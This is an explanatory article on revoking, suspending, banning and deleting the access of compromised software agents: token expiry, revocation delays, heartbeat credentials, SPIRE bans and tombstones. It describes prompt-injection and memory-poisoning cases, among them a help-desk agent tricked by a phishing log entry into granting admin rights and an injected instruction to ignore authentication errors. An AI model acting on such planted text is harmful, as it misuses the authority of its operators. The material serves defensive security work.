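# Revoking and Re-admitting Compromised Software Agents

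## What an agent's access consists of and how it can be compromised

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by acting on other computer systems and chooses at least some of the steps itself. In most current agents, a large language model makes those choices. An agent needs access to do its work, such as permission to read a database, send a message or place an order. An agent counts as compromised when its operator can no longer trust its credentials, instructions, stored data, host or behaviour. The operator then has to decide which access to withdraw, how far the withdrawal should reach, and whether the agent may ever regain access.

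Access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what, has for decades dealt mostly with employees and with programs that run the same steps each time. Agents are harder to cut off because they pass work to other agents, keep notes from one task to the next, and set up jobs that run after they have stopped. Little published research covers what should follow an attack. The review *Agents of Chaos* (2026) catalogued 452 safeguards for agents and classed 14 as corrective and only 2 as recovery measures. Those figures count proposals in papers, so they do not measure what companies do.

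### The parts of an agent's access

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a workload (a running program that, like any other, needs an identity) built around a loop. The program gathers a context made up of the user's request, its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use and the results of earlier steps. It sends the context to the language model, and the model's reply selects a tool. The program calls the tool, adds the result to the context and repeats the loop until it reaches a stopping condition. The program holds the credentials for these calls, and the model must never have access to them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with one of its own, so the text is a proposal and not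 yet a standard.

Each agent should have an identity record, an entry in a registry or identity provider that states that the agent exists, who owns it and what it may request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields of a full record. A unique identifier, an owner, and the permitted users, tools and environments would suit any program. Other fields are specific to agents, such as the model, the memory stores, the right to create sub-agents and the point at which a human must approve. The survey *AI Identity* (2026) cites an industry group's similar demand for an authoritative registry and an owner of record for every identity.

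To act, an agent presents a credential, which is a token, key or certificate that proves its identity or its rights. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out a scheme that many services follow. An issuer (in OAuth, the authorization server) checks who is asking and returns an access token, a string that represents specific permissions for a set period. The agent sends this token with each request to a verifier (the resource server), which holds the data or performs the action. The verifier checks that the token has not expired and that it covers the request.

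The issuer may also give the agent a refresh token, which the agent sends back to the issuer, typically when the access token has expired, to get a new access token. The agent never shows the refresh token to a verifier. A session is a period of access based on one credential or on a chain of such renewals, so a session can last several weeks even if each access token lasts only 60 minutes.

Much of an agent's authority comes from someone else. Delegation passes a right from one party to another, as when a buyer lets an agent order on her behalf, or the agent lets a sub-agent look up prices. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts delegation with impersonation. An agent that impersonates a user leaves log entries that look like the user's own, whereas a delegated agent uses a token that names both the user and the agent. Each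 further delegation should also narrow the rights, so that a sub-agent that looks up prices cannot buy anything.

### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company runs an agent that buys office supplies and equipment. The agent receives requests from staff, compares offers, places orders and checks invoices. Its access has the following parts.

| Part | What it does in the example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
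| Identity record | Names the agent, its owner in the purchasing department, its tools and its right to start two sub-agents | The company's identity provider |
| Private key | Proves the agent's identity to the issuer | The machine the agent runs on |
| Access token | Lets the agent read and place orders for 60 minutes | The company's issuer |
| Refresh token | Obtains the next access token without a new approval from a person | The company's issuer |
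| Two sub-agents | One compares quotations, the other matches invoices to deliveries; each holds a narrower token derived from the agent's | The issuer, at the agent's request |
| Nightly job | Reorders low stock at 02:00, with a new token that it requests under the agent's identity | A separate scheduling service |
| Memory store | Holds past prices, notes on suppliers and spending rules, which every new session reads | A company database |
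| Supplier account | Lets the agent order at a supplier's portal with a fixed key | The supplier |

The tokens are the only item in the table that the company's issuer directly controls. The memory store is not a credential, and only the supplier can cancel the key to its portal.

### Five kinds of compromise

An agent can fail through its credentials, its current instructions, its stored state, its host or its behaviour. The five cases differ in what the operator can still rely on.

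The simplest compromise is the theft of a credential from an agent that is otherwise sound. Kasselman and colleagues give the example of an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it to start a new transaction. A bearer token works for whoever holds it, and Hardt acknowledges that OAuth 2.0 gives the verifier no way to check that a token belongs to the client presenting it. Later designs tie the token to a private key, which makes a copied token much less useful. A stolen credential can no longer be trusted to show that the agent made a request, but the theft leaves the agent's model, memory and host intact.

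How much the thief gains depends on which credential he took. An access token issued at 10:00 with a one-hour lifetime and copied at 10:20 works for another 40 minutes. A refresh token lasts much longer, but the issuer must authenticate any client that has its own credentials before renewing access, so the thief would also need the purchasing agent's private key. The fixed key to the supplier's portal has no expiry time and works without a second credential. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys like this an antipattern because they are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to an identity.

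An attacker can also compromise an agent without tampering with its credentials, by placing instructions in material the agent will read while it works. This is called prompt injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a help-desk agent investigating why a user named Bob cannot log in. An entry in the support log, from a phishing address, describes Bob as a verified administrator who needs elevated privileges to test the login. The agent accepts the entry, changes its plan and uses genuine credentials to run the command that makes Bob an administrator.

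Surapani and colleagues classify such cases as authorization bypass, because text from an untrusted source ends up determining how the agent uses the user's authority. For the purchasing agent, that text might be in a supplier's quotation. The compromised asset is the context, meaning the instructions the agent is acting on at that moment. Keeping credentials out of the model's reach prevents it from disclosing them, but it can still direct the agent to use them harmfully.

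In the next step of the help-desk case, the hostile input poisons the agent's memory. The agent records "Bob has admin" in its persistent memory, and in a later session it trusts Bob's requests more because of the note. Its stored state can then no longer be trusted, and neither can its tools or the configuration that holds its standing instructions if someone has tampered with them. *AgentCanary* (2026), an evaluation of agents in working software environments, planted malicious notes in agents' memory in advance and found that most models were vulnerable and that the effects extended to later, apparently harmless requests.

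An agent's memory can mislead it even without an attacker. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five agent-memory systems with a withdrawn company policy and its replacement. Two of the systems returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher, though one did so only after a change to a default setting. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

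A compromised host is worse than any of these because it exposes the other parts too. An intruder who controls the purchasing agent's machine can read the tokens, change the program and falsify what the agent logs about itself. Secure hardware can make the private key hard to copy, but an intruder who stays on the machine may still be able to use the key there. The operator can no longer trust the host or anything it reports. Issuers can partly defend against this with attestation, which is evidence about the host and its software that they check before granting or renewing a credential. Kasselman and colleagues mention evidence ranging from hardware measurements to the operator's own assertions and require no particular form. The check covers only the moment the issuer makes it, so an intrusion at 10:05 does not invalidate a token issued at 10:00.

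The remaining case needs no attacker and no false data. A buyer asks the purchasing agent to restock printer paper as cheaply as possible, and the agent orders a two-year supply because the unit price is lower. The token permits orders, so the verifier accepts this one. Surapani and colleagues trace such failures to the gap between a goal in ordinary language and the permissions that a service can check. An OAuth permission such as "files.read" cannot specify the task's purpose, the permitted recipients or a limit on the number of calls. Access can also widen when a tool gains new functions, without any change to the agent's code. The researchers assume that language models are unreliable, not malicious, and conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself. In this case, the agent's behaviour has become untrustworthy, meaning the way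 its model and instructions turn a goal into actions.

These five cases can look alike from the outside. An order for 400 laptops at 10:25 with a valid token is consistent with any of them, and the operator will often have to act before knowing which one it is.

### Ending a session and removing an identity

Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or grant before it expires. South uses the word for immediately ending an agent's active session, and distinguishes it from deprovisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and entitlements. South separates the two because a compromised identity that the operator has only revoked may remain a "dormant but persistent threat", keeping its registration and its trust relationships with other services.

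According to South, a company deprovisioning an agent first deletes its identity at the central identity provider, which also invalidates the attached credentials. The provider then notifies every connected organisation so that each can remove the agent from its access lists. Someone must also take over or shut down the data stores and other resources the agent owned.

South argues from how identity systems work and gives no count of incidents, but the purchasing agent shows how the threat would arise. Suppose the operator revokes the access token and the refresh token at 10:30 and does nothing else. The identity record still lists the agent as active, so when the scheduler requests a token under that record at 02:00, the issuer grants it and the nightly job places its orders. Deleting the identity would have prevented this, but would also have lost the audit records. Surapani and colleagues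 preserve those records by keeping revocation separate from deletion, with suspended and retired states between the two.

The revocation at 10:30 helps if a credential was stolen. The thief can no longer use the old refresh token to get new tokens, and his access token stops working at once if the verifier checks each token with the issuer. A verifier that checks tokens on its own may keep accepting it until 11:00. The sub-agents' own tokens may outlast the one they came from. If the thief also copied the key to the supplier's portal, he can keep ordering there. If he found the token in a log file, the agent's next token may well end up in the same file.

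Revoking an agent's token may not stop orders it has already sent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can remain after a token is revoked: credentials derived from it, permissions that a service has cached, work that a service has already accepted, and actions that can be taken without a token check. In a constructed example from the paper, the controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled and revokes the token, and the local process exits. But a message is already waiting in a queue, and a remote worker can still use it to turn a reservation into a completed action. A fraudulent order could reach the supplier in the same way.

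For the other kinds of compromise, revocation does little more than interrupt the agent. An agent misled by a quotation starts its next session with a fresh context, but the quotation is still in the mailbox and the agent may read it again the next time it compares offers. Poisoned memory is stored outside the session, so the next session loads the false note and acts on it with a new, valid token. An intruder on the host can use the agent's key to request a new token, and will get it unless the issuer detects the intrusion when it checks the host. The agent that ordered two years of paper returns with the same model, instructions and permissions.

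Deprovisioning would close some of these routes. The issuer would refuse both the scheduler and the intruder because the identity record would be gone. The supplier's account would close only when the supplier acted on the notice. The memory store would still contain the false note, so a replacement agent with a new name would be compromised from the start if it inherited the store.

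## Expiry, refused renewal and explicit revocation

An agent loses access when its token expires, when the issuer refuses to renew it, or when someone revokes it early. Expiry is automatic, but refusing renewal requires a decision by the issuer. Early revocation requires both a decision by the issuer and a way to notify every verifier that might still accept the token.

### Expiry and renewal

The issuer sets a token's expiry time when it creates the token, and the verifier checks that time against its own clock. The purchasing agent's 10:00 token stops working at 11:00 even if the issuer is offline and every message about the token is lost. Expiry therefore protects against lost revocation messages and forgotten credentials, such as a token left in the log of a finished project. The fixed key to the supplier's portal does not expire, so it has neither protection.

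Short-lived workload certificates work the same way. A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a program's identity, and the program proves that it holds the matching private key. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts typical lifetimes at 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth access tokens and 5 to 15 minutes for short-lived certificates, though certificates from SPIRE, a system that issues identities to running programs, typically last an hour. An operator who relies on short lifetimes alone stops renewing a certificate and waits for it to expire instead of revoking it.

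Waiting for access to expire works only if renewal stops. The purchasing agent's software renews its access automatically, whether or not the agent has been compromised. The issuer will refuse only if someone has revoked the refresh token or blocked the identity record, or if attestation finds a fault on the host.

Renewal can expose a thief. Hardt's OAuth framework describes rotation, in which the issuer provides a new refresh token at each renewal and retires the old one. If a thief has copied the token and both the thief and the agent try to renew, one of them will present a retired token. That reveals the theft, but not which of the two is the thief. Rotation doesn't reveal the theft if the agent has stopped running and only the thief renews.

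Short lifetimes can also interrupt healthy agents. South points out that a long task can outlive its first access token. Matching a year's invoices might take three hours, which would require two renewals with 60-minute tokens and 35 with five-minute ones. If the issuer is down when a renewal is due, the agent stops partway through the job. Renewing early covers brief outages, but with a five-minute token it allows for a few minutes of downtime at most.

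Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026), in *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity*, propose making a credential's validity depend on the state of the machine instead of an expiry date. Hardware holds the agent's key and lets the agent use it only while certain conditions hold. Once they fail, the agent can no longer prove its identity, even if its credential has not expired. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force) from July 2026. It would help most against a stolen key or a tampered host. An agent misled by a quotation would keep its access if its machine was healthy.

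### Revoking a token at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard request for withdrawing an OAuth token before it expires. The client sends the token and its credentials to a revocation address at the issuer, which checks that the token belongs to that client and then invalidates it. The standard requires issuers to accept these requests for refresh tokens and recommends that they accept them for access tokens.

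The effect of a revocation request depends on which token the client sends. If it sends a refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate every access token from the same grant. But the standard lets an issuer revoke an access token and leave the refresh token valid. If an operator revokes only the purchasing agent's access token at 10:10, the agent may use its refresh token to get a new one at 10:11.

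Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation request for cleaning up after a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and do not present it as a defence against stolen tokens. Only the client that holds a token can make the request, so an agent under an intruder's control would have to ask for its own token to be revoked. The operator must instead use the issuer's administrative controls, which the standard permits but does not define.

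*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security team's incident tool could send to a token issuer. The issuer then revokes all of a user's existing tokens and requires the user to log in again before it issues new ones. This too is an individual draft, and it was due to expire on 29 August 2026. A fresh login is an obstacle for a thief who lacks the user's password, but it would be a much weaker one for an agent that logs in with a key stored on a compromised host.

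Under RFC 7009, the issuer returns the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for one that was already invalid, so a successful reply does not show that the request revoked anything. The RFC also warns of a delay during which the revocation has reached some servers but not others. If the revocation service reports that it is unavailable, the client must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

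### How a revocation reaches the verifier

A verifier can check a signed token on its own with only the issuer's public key. But API Evangelist (2026), a site about programming interfaces, explains that the signature proves only that the issuer made a statement and that nobody altered it, not that the issuer still wants the verifier to honour it. Revoking a token does not change it, so the verifier has to learn about the revocation from another source.

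With introspection, the verifier sends the token to the issuer to check whether it is still active. Some OAuth tokens require this step because they are only reference numbers for data that the issuer stores. If the verifier checks at every request, a revocation takes effect at the agent's next call. But an agent that makes 10 calls a second then causes 10 queries a second at the issuer, so a verifier may cache each answer and reuse it for a few minutes. The main weakness of this method is that the verifier may accept a revoked token until the cached answer expires.

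A status list reduces the number of queries. The issuer publishes a compact file in which each credential has a fixed position, and the value at that position shows whether the credential is still valid. Verifiers download the file and look up credentials locally. A revocation has no effect at a verifier until the verifier downloads the next edition of the file, and a verifier that cannot download it has only the old one.

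The issuer can also push notice of a revocation to the services that accept its tokens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework specifies how services send each other signed security events, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as the end of a session. Continuous access evaluation is the broader practice of reconsidering access while a token is still valid. In Microsoft's version, the identity service notifies participating services of events such as a disabled account, and those services then reject the token and send the client back to the issuer. Pushing events avoids constant queries, but it works only if the events are delivered.

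Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested whether a delivery receipt shows that a revocation is being enforced. They ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server, with eight gateways that verified calls to a file store and a database. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the event, so the delivery looked successful from Keycloak's side. Its gateways allowed all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in the test. Once the researchers restored the connection, the gateways allowed none.

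The proportion follows from how the researchers divided the calls between the gateways, and it does not estimate how often such faults occur. In a further test with the same kind of fault, a live agent that chose its own next step made 344 calls after the revocation, which caused 145 changes to files or data. Without the fault, the gateways denied all 31 of its attempted calls. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it now refuses the agent and separate monitoring of the file store and database has found no further changes over a set period. They note that the completion notice in Parecki's draft covers only the issuer's side.

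*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a way to stop the agent without relying on each verifier to receive notice of the revocation. A component on the agent's machine holds keys in secure hardware, subscribes to Shared Signals events, and destroys the keys when the identity provider revokes the agent. The agent's access tokens work only with a fresh signature from the matching key, so even a verifier that has not been notified would reject its next request. The design still depends on the revocation event reaching the component, and an intruder who controls the machine's network connection might be able to hold it back.

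### Denying every token issued before a set time

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets an operator end sessions of a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. The operator attaches a rule to the role that denies every request made with credentials issued before a chosen moment. The rule doesn't depend on a list of tokens, so it also blocks forgotten sessions and stolen copies that the operator doesn't know about. Healthy programs that share the role also lose access until they start new sessions.

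A cut-off does not block tokens issued after it. Suppose the operator sets the cut-off at 10:10:00 but the issuer keeps renewing tokens until 10:10:30. A token issued at 10:10:15 is newer than the cut-off and works for its full hour. The operator should therefore stop renewal before setting the cut-off. If the compromised program is still allowed to take on the role, it can start a new session and continue operating.

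### Calculating the remaining exposure

How much a revoked agent can still do depends on three quantities. Let *r* be the life left in the token at the moment of revocation, *d* the longest delay before the verifier acts on the revocation, and *v* the number of calls that the agent makes per second. A verifier that never checks status accepts the token until it expires. A verifier that does check accepts it until the revocation takes effect there or the token expires, whichever comes first. The largest possible number of calls after revocation is therefore:

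- without status checks, *v* × *r*
- with status checks, *v* × min(*r*, *d*)

Both formulas assume that the agent cannot obtain a new token. If it can, its access starts again with each renewal, and the total has no limit.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 10 calls a second and the operator revokes its 60-minute token at 10:10, ten minutes after issue. A verifier that does not check status can accept 30,000 more calls in the 50 minutes before the token expires. If the verifier checks status but caches each answer for five minutes, it can accept up to 3,000 more calls, because its last check may have been just before 10:10. If the agent can still renew its token, it can make 864,000 calls a day until someone notices.

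The next table varies the time of revocation and adds a verifier whose status information can be 15 minutes old.

| Revocation at | Life left in the token | Calls without status checks | Calls with a 5-minute delay | Calls with a 15-minute delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:10 | 50 minutes | 30,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 10:40 | 20 minutes | 12,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 10:58 | 2 minutes | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

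The delay *d* covers every step between the issuer's decision and the verifier's refusal. If the issuer publishes a new status list every 15 minutes and the verifier keeps each copy for up to five minutes after a newer one appears, *d* is 20 minutes. A verifier whose clock is a minute slow accepts an expired token for an extra minute. The formulas leave out whatever happened before the revocation, such as the 6,000 calls that an agent already misbehaving at 10:00 had made by 10:10.

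### Limits on the number of operations

All of these figures grow with the agent's speed. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) proposes a credential that covers a fixed number of operations, *n*, instead of a fixed time. Once the agent has used up its allowance, it must ask the issuer for more, and the issuer refuses if it has revoked the agent. A revoked agent can therefore perform at most *n* more operations, however fast it works. South recommends such limits because nobody can guarantee that a revocation will reach a whole system in time.

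Parakhin compared this method with others in a simulation of an agent that performed 100 operations per time step. After revocation at the start, the agent could still perform 6,000 operations with a credential that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 with a status check every 23 steps, 500 with a broadcast that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a limit of 50 operations. These results match Parakhin's formulas because the simulation applies the same rules, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence of how real services behave.

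The advantage of a count limit shrinks when agents work slowly. In another of Parakhin's scenarios, ten agents in a bank each acted about once every two steps. A limit of 60 operations allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 for ordinary expiry and 14.9 for a broadcast. A count limit is most useful for an agent that can do a lot of damage in the seconds or minutes before a revocation takes effect.

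A lower limit requires more frequent renewals. Parakhin estimates that with a limit of 50, 2% of operations need an extra exchange with the issuer, and that a limit of 10 raises the share to 10%. At 10 calls a second, the purchasing agent would use up 50 operations in five seconds, so an outage at the issuer would stop even a healthy agent almost at once.

The count also doesn't restrict which operations the agent chooses, so a limit that allows 50 harmless price enquiries could also allow 50 orders for laptops. The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with five permissions and a limit of 50 on each could perform 250 operations. Someone other than the agent must keep the count, because an intruder on the host could change a counter stored there. If several verifiers accept the same credential, they need a shared count, or a thief could use the full limit at each of them.

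### Credentials that depend on a parent's heartbeat

Deochake starts from a different problem, that of sub-agents that keep working after the operator has shut down their parent agent. In his design, a sub-agent's credential is valid only together with a recent heartbeat, a short signed message that the parent sends at regular intervals.

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs the number of the current interval with a key that it uses for nothing else, and sends the result to its sub-agents.
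2. When a sub-agent makes a request, the verifier sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs that number together with its latest heartbeat.
3. The verifier checks both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and rejects it if it is more than 30 seconds old.

The verifier needs a copy of the parent's public key and a reasonably accurate clock, but no connection to the issuer. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the sub-agents lose access even if no revocation message reaches anyone. The random number guards against replay, because a thief who records one request cannot reuse it to answer the next challenge.

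The longest delay is the maximum age of a heartbeat plus one interval, plus any difference between the clocks. When the clocks agree, this is 40 seconds, long enough for a sub-agent making 10 calls a second to make 400 calls. If the verifier's clock is 30 seconds slow, the delay rises to 70 seconds. The measured delay stayed within the limit in most of Deochake's tests, but one test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds against a stated limit of 8.

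Deochake also tried the design on five working agents that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. After he shut down their parent, agents with ordinary hour-long tokens made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for the rest of the hour. Agents with heartbeat credentials made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and then none. In a separate test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors. The agent kept trying, and the verifier refused all 10 attempts.

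His main claim, a ninetyfold improvement, comes from comparing 40 seconds with the full one-hour lifetime of a token whose status nobody checks. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A verifier that checked with the issuer at every call would detect a revocation sooner than the heartbeats allow, as long as the issuer answered. The design is most useful where verifiers often lose contact with the issuer.

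Lost heartbeats can cut off healthy agents. In a simulation with 100 sub-agents, verifiers refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost. A longer network failure between a parent and its sub-agents would stop every sub-agent, including any in the middle of a task. The parent can send heartbeats in advance to cover a planned disconnection, but revoked sub-agents can then use the stored heartbeats too.

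A heartbeat shows that the parent is running but not that it can be trusted. If a quotation has misled the purchasing agent, it still sends heartbeats, and its two sub-agents keep their access until the operator intervenes. Someone who stole the heartbeat key could produce valid heartbeats until the operator told every verifier to stop trusting that key. Deochake relies on secure hardware to prevent this theft, but an intruder on the parent's machine might still use the key there.

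Deochake suggests giving the tokens a long expiry time, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats determine when access ends. This creates a further risk if the scheme is introduced gradually, since a verifier that has not yet added the heartbeat check would accept such a token until it expires.

### When the verifier cannot check

A verifier that depends on fresh status information needs a rule for when it can't get any. It can fail open, which means accepting the token anyway, or fail closed, which means refusing it. Suppose the issuer's status service goes down at 10:09, the operator revokes the purchasing agent through a separate system at 10:10, and the status service recovers at 10:40. A verifier that fails open may accept 18,000 calls from the agent in the 30 minutes after revocation. A verifier that fails closed stops accepting the agent by 10:14, when its last status response, valid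 for five minutes, expires, but it also turns away every other agent that needs a status check.

If an attacker overloads the status service, he can keep a revoked token working at verifiers that fail open, while verifiers that fail closed bring the company's purchasing to a halt.

Pushed events tend to fail open, even if nobody chose that behaviour, because a verifier can't tell a broken connection from a period with no revocations. This is why the cut-off gateways in Liu and colleagues' experiment kept accepting calls. Regular test messages would help if the verifier treats a missing message as a fault. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no protocol can force an unreachable gateway to learn of a revocation. Expiry, an operation limit or a missing heartbeat can still end access there.

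*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) sorts permissions into three tiers by risk. The riskiest permission in a request determines which tier's checking rule applies.

| Tier | How the verifier checks revocation | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1: lower risk | Against a revocation list that the registry must update within 15 minutes | A signature from the agent's key only where the permission or service requires it |
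| 2: sensitive operations | Live, at the registry, on every interaction | A signature from the agent's key on every request |
| 3: regulated or high-value operations | Live, as in tier 2, plus a check that nobody has revoked the agent's certificate | Agent and service both present certificates when they connect |

Live checks in tiers 2 and 3 fail closed. Operators may not choose a lower tier just because it is faster or more available. Under tier 1, the purchasing agent could make about 9,000 calls after a revocation at 10:10, and more if the verifier was slow to fetch the new list. Under tier 2, the verifier would refuse the agent's first call after the registry recorded the revocation.

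The signature in tier 2 guards against replay. It covers the type of request, the address of the service and the token, and the verifier keeps a record of the signatures it has already accepted. The verifier must also reject any signature more than 300 seconds old, unless it supplies its own one-time value. An attacker who captures a signed request therefore cannot send it again or redirect it to another service. However, a compromised agent that still holds its key can sign any number of new requests, and only the revocation check will stop those.

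Singla's text is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026 that expires on 12 December 2026. Singla marked it as intended for the standards track, but this does not imply endorsement by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which asks readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

The purchasing agent's company could apply the same idea without adopting the protocol. Its verifiers could accept a price enquiry based on a 15-minute-old list but refuse any order they could not check live. During an outage, the agent could still compare offers, but even an uncompromised agent could not restock anything until the issuer recovered.

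## Suspension, eviction, ban and deletion of an identity

When an agent is compromised, the operator must decide both whether to end the identity's current access and whether the same identity may obtain access again. Suspension blocks an identity but keeps its record, so the operator can lift the block later. Eviction removes an agent but lets it rejoin by proving its identity again, while a ban removes the agent and does not let it rejoin. Deletion removes the identity's record. The meanings of these terms vary between systems, and "revoked" can mean anything from a temporary hold to permanent exclusion.

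GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, the manual for a system that manages agents' permissions, classifies each agent as active, suspended or revoked. A suspended agent cannot receive new delegated rights until someone reactivates it, and a revoked agent can never receive them again. Neither suspension nor revocation cancels the tokens an agent already holds, which work until they expire because verifiers check them without contacting the issuer.

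If the company used this system and permanently revoked the purchasing agent at 10:10, the agent would never get another token, but it could still place orders until 11:00 with the one issued at 10:00. The AWS cut-off instead ends existing sessions but lets the program start a new one.

When an operator suspects a compromise, GDP Labs recommends suspending the agent at once, checking the audit logs and the chain of delegations, and revoking only if the compromise is confirmed. Suspending first has no disadvantage in this design, since revocation would not stop existing tokens any sooner, and it avoids permanently excluding an agent over a false alarm. To limit the access that remains through those tokens, the manual recommends giving them short lifetimes.

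### Eviction and ban in SPIRE

SPIRE, which issues identities to running programs, has separate operations for eviction and ban. Its documentation uses "agent" for a helper program that runs on each machine, called a node agent here. The node agent proves the machine's identity to a central SPIRE server. It then requests certificates for the programs on that machine, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains. The purchasing agent would be one of those programs.

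The interface reference on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents software written in the Go language, defines the operations that control a node agent's membership.

| Operation | Effect | Who may call it |
|---|---|---|
| AttestAgent | Checks evidence about the machine and issues a certificate to the node agent | Any caller, since the node agent has no certificate yet |
| RenewAgent | Issues the node agent's next certificate | A node agent with its current certificate |
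| DeleteAgent | Removes the node agent, which may return through AttestAgent | A local caller, or one with an administrator's certificate |
| BanAgent | Removes the node agent and blocks its return through AttestAgent | The same callers as DeleteAgent |
| CreateJoinToken | Creates a token with which a node agent can join | The same callers as DeleteAgent |

Suppose an operator evicts the node agent on the purchasing agent's machine at 10:10. The server no longer accepts the node agent's old certificate for renewal, so the node agent has to attest again with evidence about the machine. This would help against a thief who had only the certificate, because the thief could not supply that evidence. It would do little against an intruder on the machine if the intrusion did not affect the evidence, because the machine would pass attestation again and the intruder would regain access.

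Eviction can be brief. An evicted node agent used to need a restart before it could rejoin. *spire-agent*, a change the developer sorindumitru submitted to SPIRE's code, lets the agent attest again without restarting, because restarts caused noticeable delays for the programs it served. This is useful for routine maintenance, but an agent that an operator evicts and expects to stay out may rejoin within moments.

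In SPIRE, a ban keeps a node agent out until someone calls DeleteAgent, the same operation that removes an active node agent. If one administrator bans a node agent and a colleague later deletes it to be safe, the colleague has lifted the ban. A clean-up script that deletes idle node agents could also lift bans, but it could skip banned node agents because SPIRE can list them separately.

Banning a node agent does not ban the programs it serves. The purchasing agent's certificate, issued at 10:00 for one hour, may still work until 11:00. A signed token may still work for up to five minutes, the default lifetime in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The purchasing agent could also move to another machine and obtain a new certificate through the node agent there.

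To prevent this, the operator must also delete the purchasing agent's registration entry, the record that specifies when the server issues that identity. SPIRE has commands to create, update and delete these entries, but none to ban them, so an administrator who didn't know about the incident could recreate the entry.

### Evidence that works only once

Some attestation methods trust evidence only on its first use. The server refuses it afterwards, usually because someone could copy it or another program on the machine could obtain it. A join token, for example, works only once. An administrator creates the token and gives it to one new node agent, and by default it expires after ten minutes.

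For a node agent that joined with such a token, eviction has much the same effect as a ban. The test that accompanies sorindumitru's change checks that an evicted node agent with a suitable certificate rejoins by itself and that one with a join token stays out. Eviction can therefore interrupt the first agent for seconds but exclude the second until an administrator issues another token.

The rule can also exclude a healthy machine. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, a node agent that keeps its private key only in memory must attest again after every restart. If it joined with a join token, it needs a new token each time. The server can't tell such a restart from an attempt to reuse a stolen token, so it rejects both.

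With other methods, the machine can produce the same evidence again. For example, a cloud provider may give any program running on a virtual machine a signed document about that machine. To accept this evidence only once, the server must keep a record that the machine has already attested. If someone deletes that record, the server may accept the old evidence as new.

SPIRE's clean-up settings avoid this by default. SPIFFE describes an option that periodically deletes the records of node agents whose certificates expired long ago. The option skips machines that cannot attest again unless the operator explicitly includes them, and it never deletes a banned record. A ban therefore remains in place after the agent's certificate expires.

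### Deleting the identity through SCIM

South suggests using SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) for the deprovisioning described earlier. SCIM is a protocol for creating, changing and removing accounts in many applications from one directory. An experimental extension adds a record type for agents, so the company could remove an agent by the same process it uses when an employee leaves.

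The directory would send a SCIM DELETE request for the agent's record to each connected application. South describes this deletion as irrevocable, but it depends on every application carrying out the request. A supplier that doesn't support SCIM would need a separate notice.

Deletion and a SPIRE ban address different dangers. South calls for deletion so that no unused account or trust relationship is left for an attacker to exploit. SPIRE keeps a banned node agent's record so that the server can recognise and refuse that agent later. If an operator deletes everything about the purchasing agent, no automatic way to recognise it remains.

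RFC 7644, the standard for the SCIM protocol, allows an application to keep a deleted record internally but requires it to answer later requests as though the record did not exist. It also advises against letting a deleted user block the creation of a new user with the same name. This is useful when a company hires a second J. Smith, but it also means that someone can delete an agent called "purchasing-agent" at 10:10 and a script can create it again at 10:30 without causing an error.

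Such a script need not be malicious. Many companies keep a file that lists the programs they want to run, and a deployment tool regularly creates whatever is missing. If the security team deletes the agent's identity but nobody edits the file, the tool will recreate the identity with its old permissions and no record of the compromise.

Open registration could also let a deleted agent return by registering again, under the same name or a new one. South warns that Dynamic Client Registration, which lets a program register itself with a service and obtain credentials, can produce large numbers of clients with no link to an accountable person.

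Deleting an identity removes the barrier to return if the barrier was part of the deleted record and someone who doesn't know about the decision can create another record. Deletion carries less risk if a person must approve every new identity and checks past incidents first.

### A record that bars readmission

The company can get the benefits of both approaches by deleting the agent's permissions and credentials while keeping a small record, which engineers often call a tombstone, that bars the agent's return. The purchasing agent's tombstone would contain its old identifier, the fingerprints of its keys, the date and reason for its removal, and the name of the person who made the decision. It would contain no permissions, so an attacker who reactivated it would gain nothing directly.

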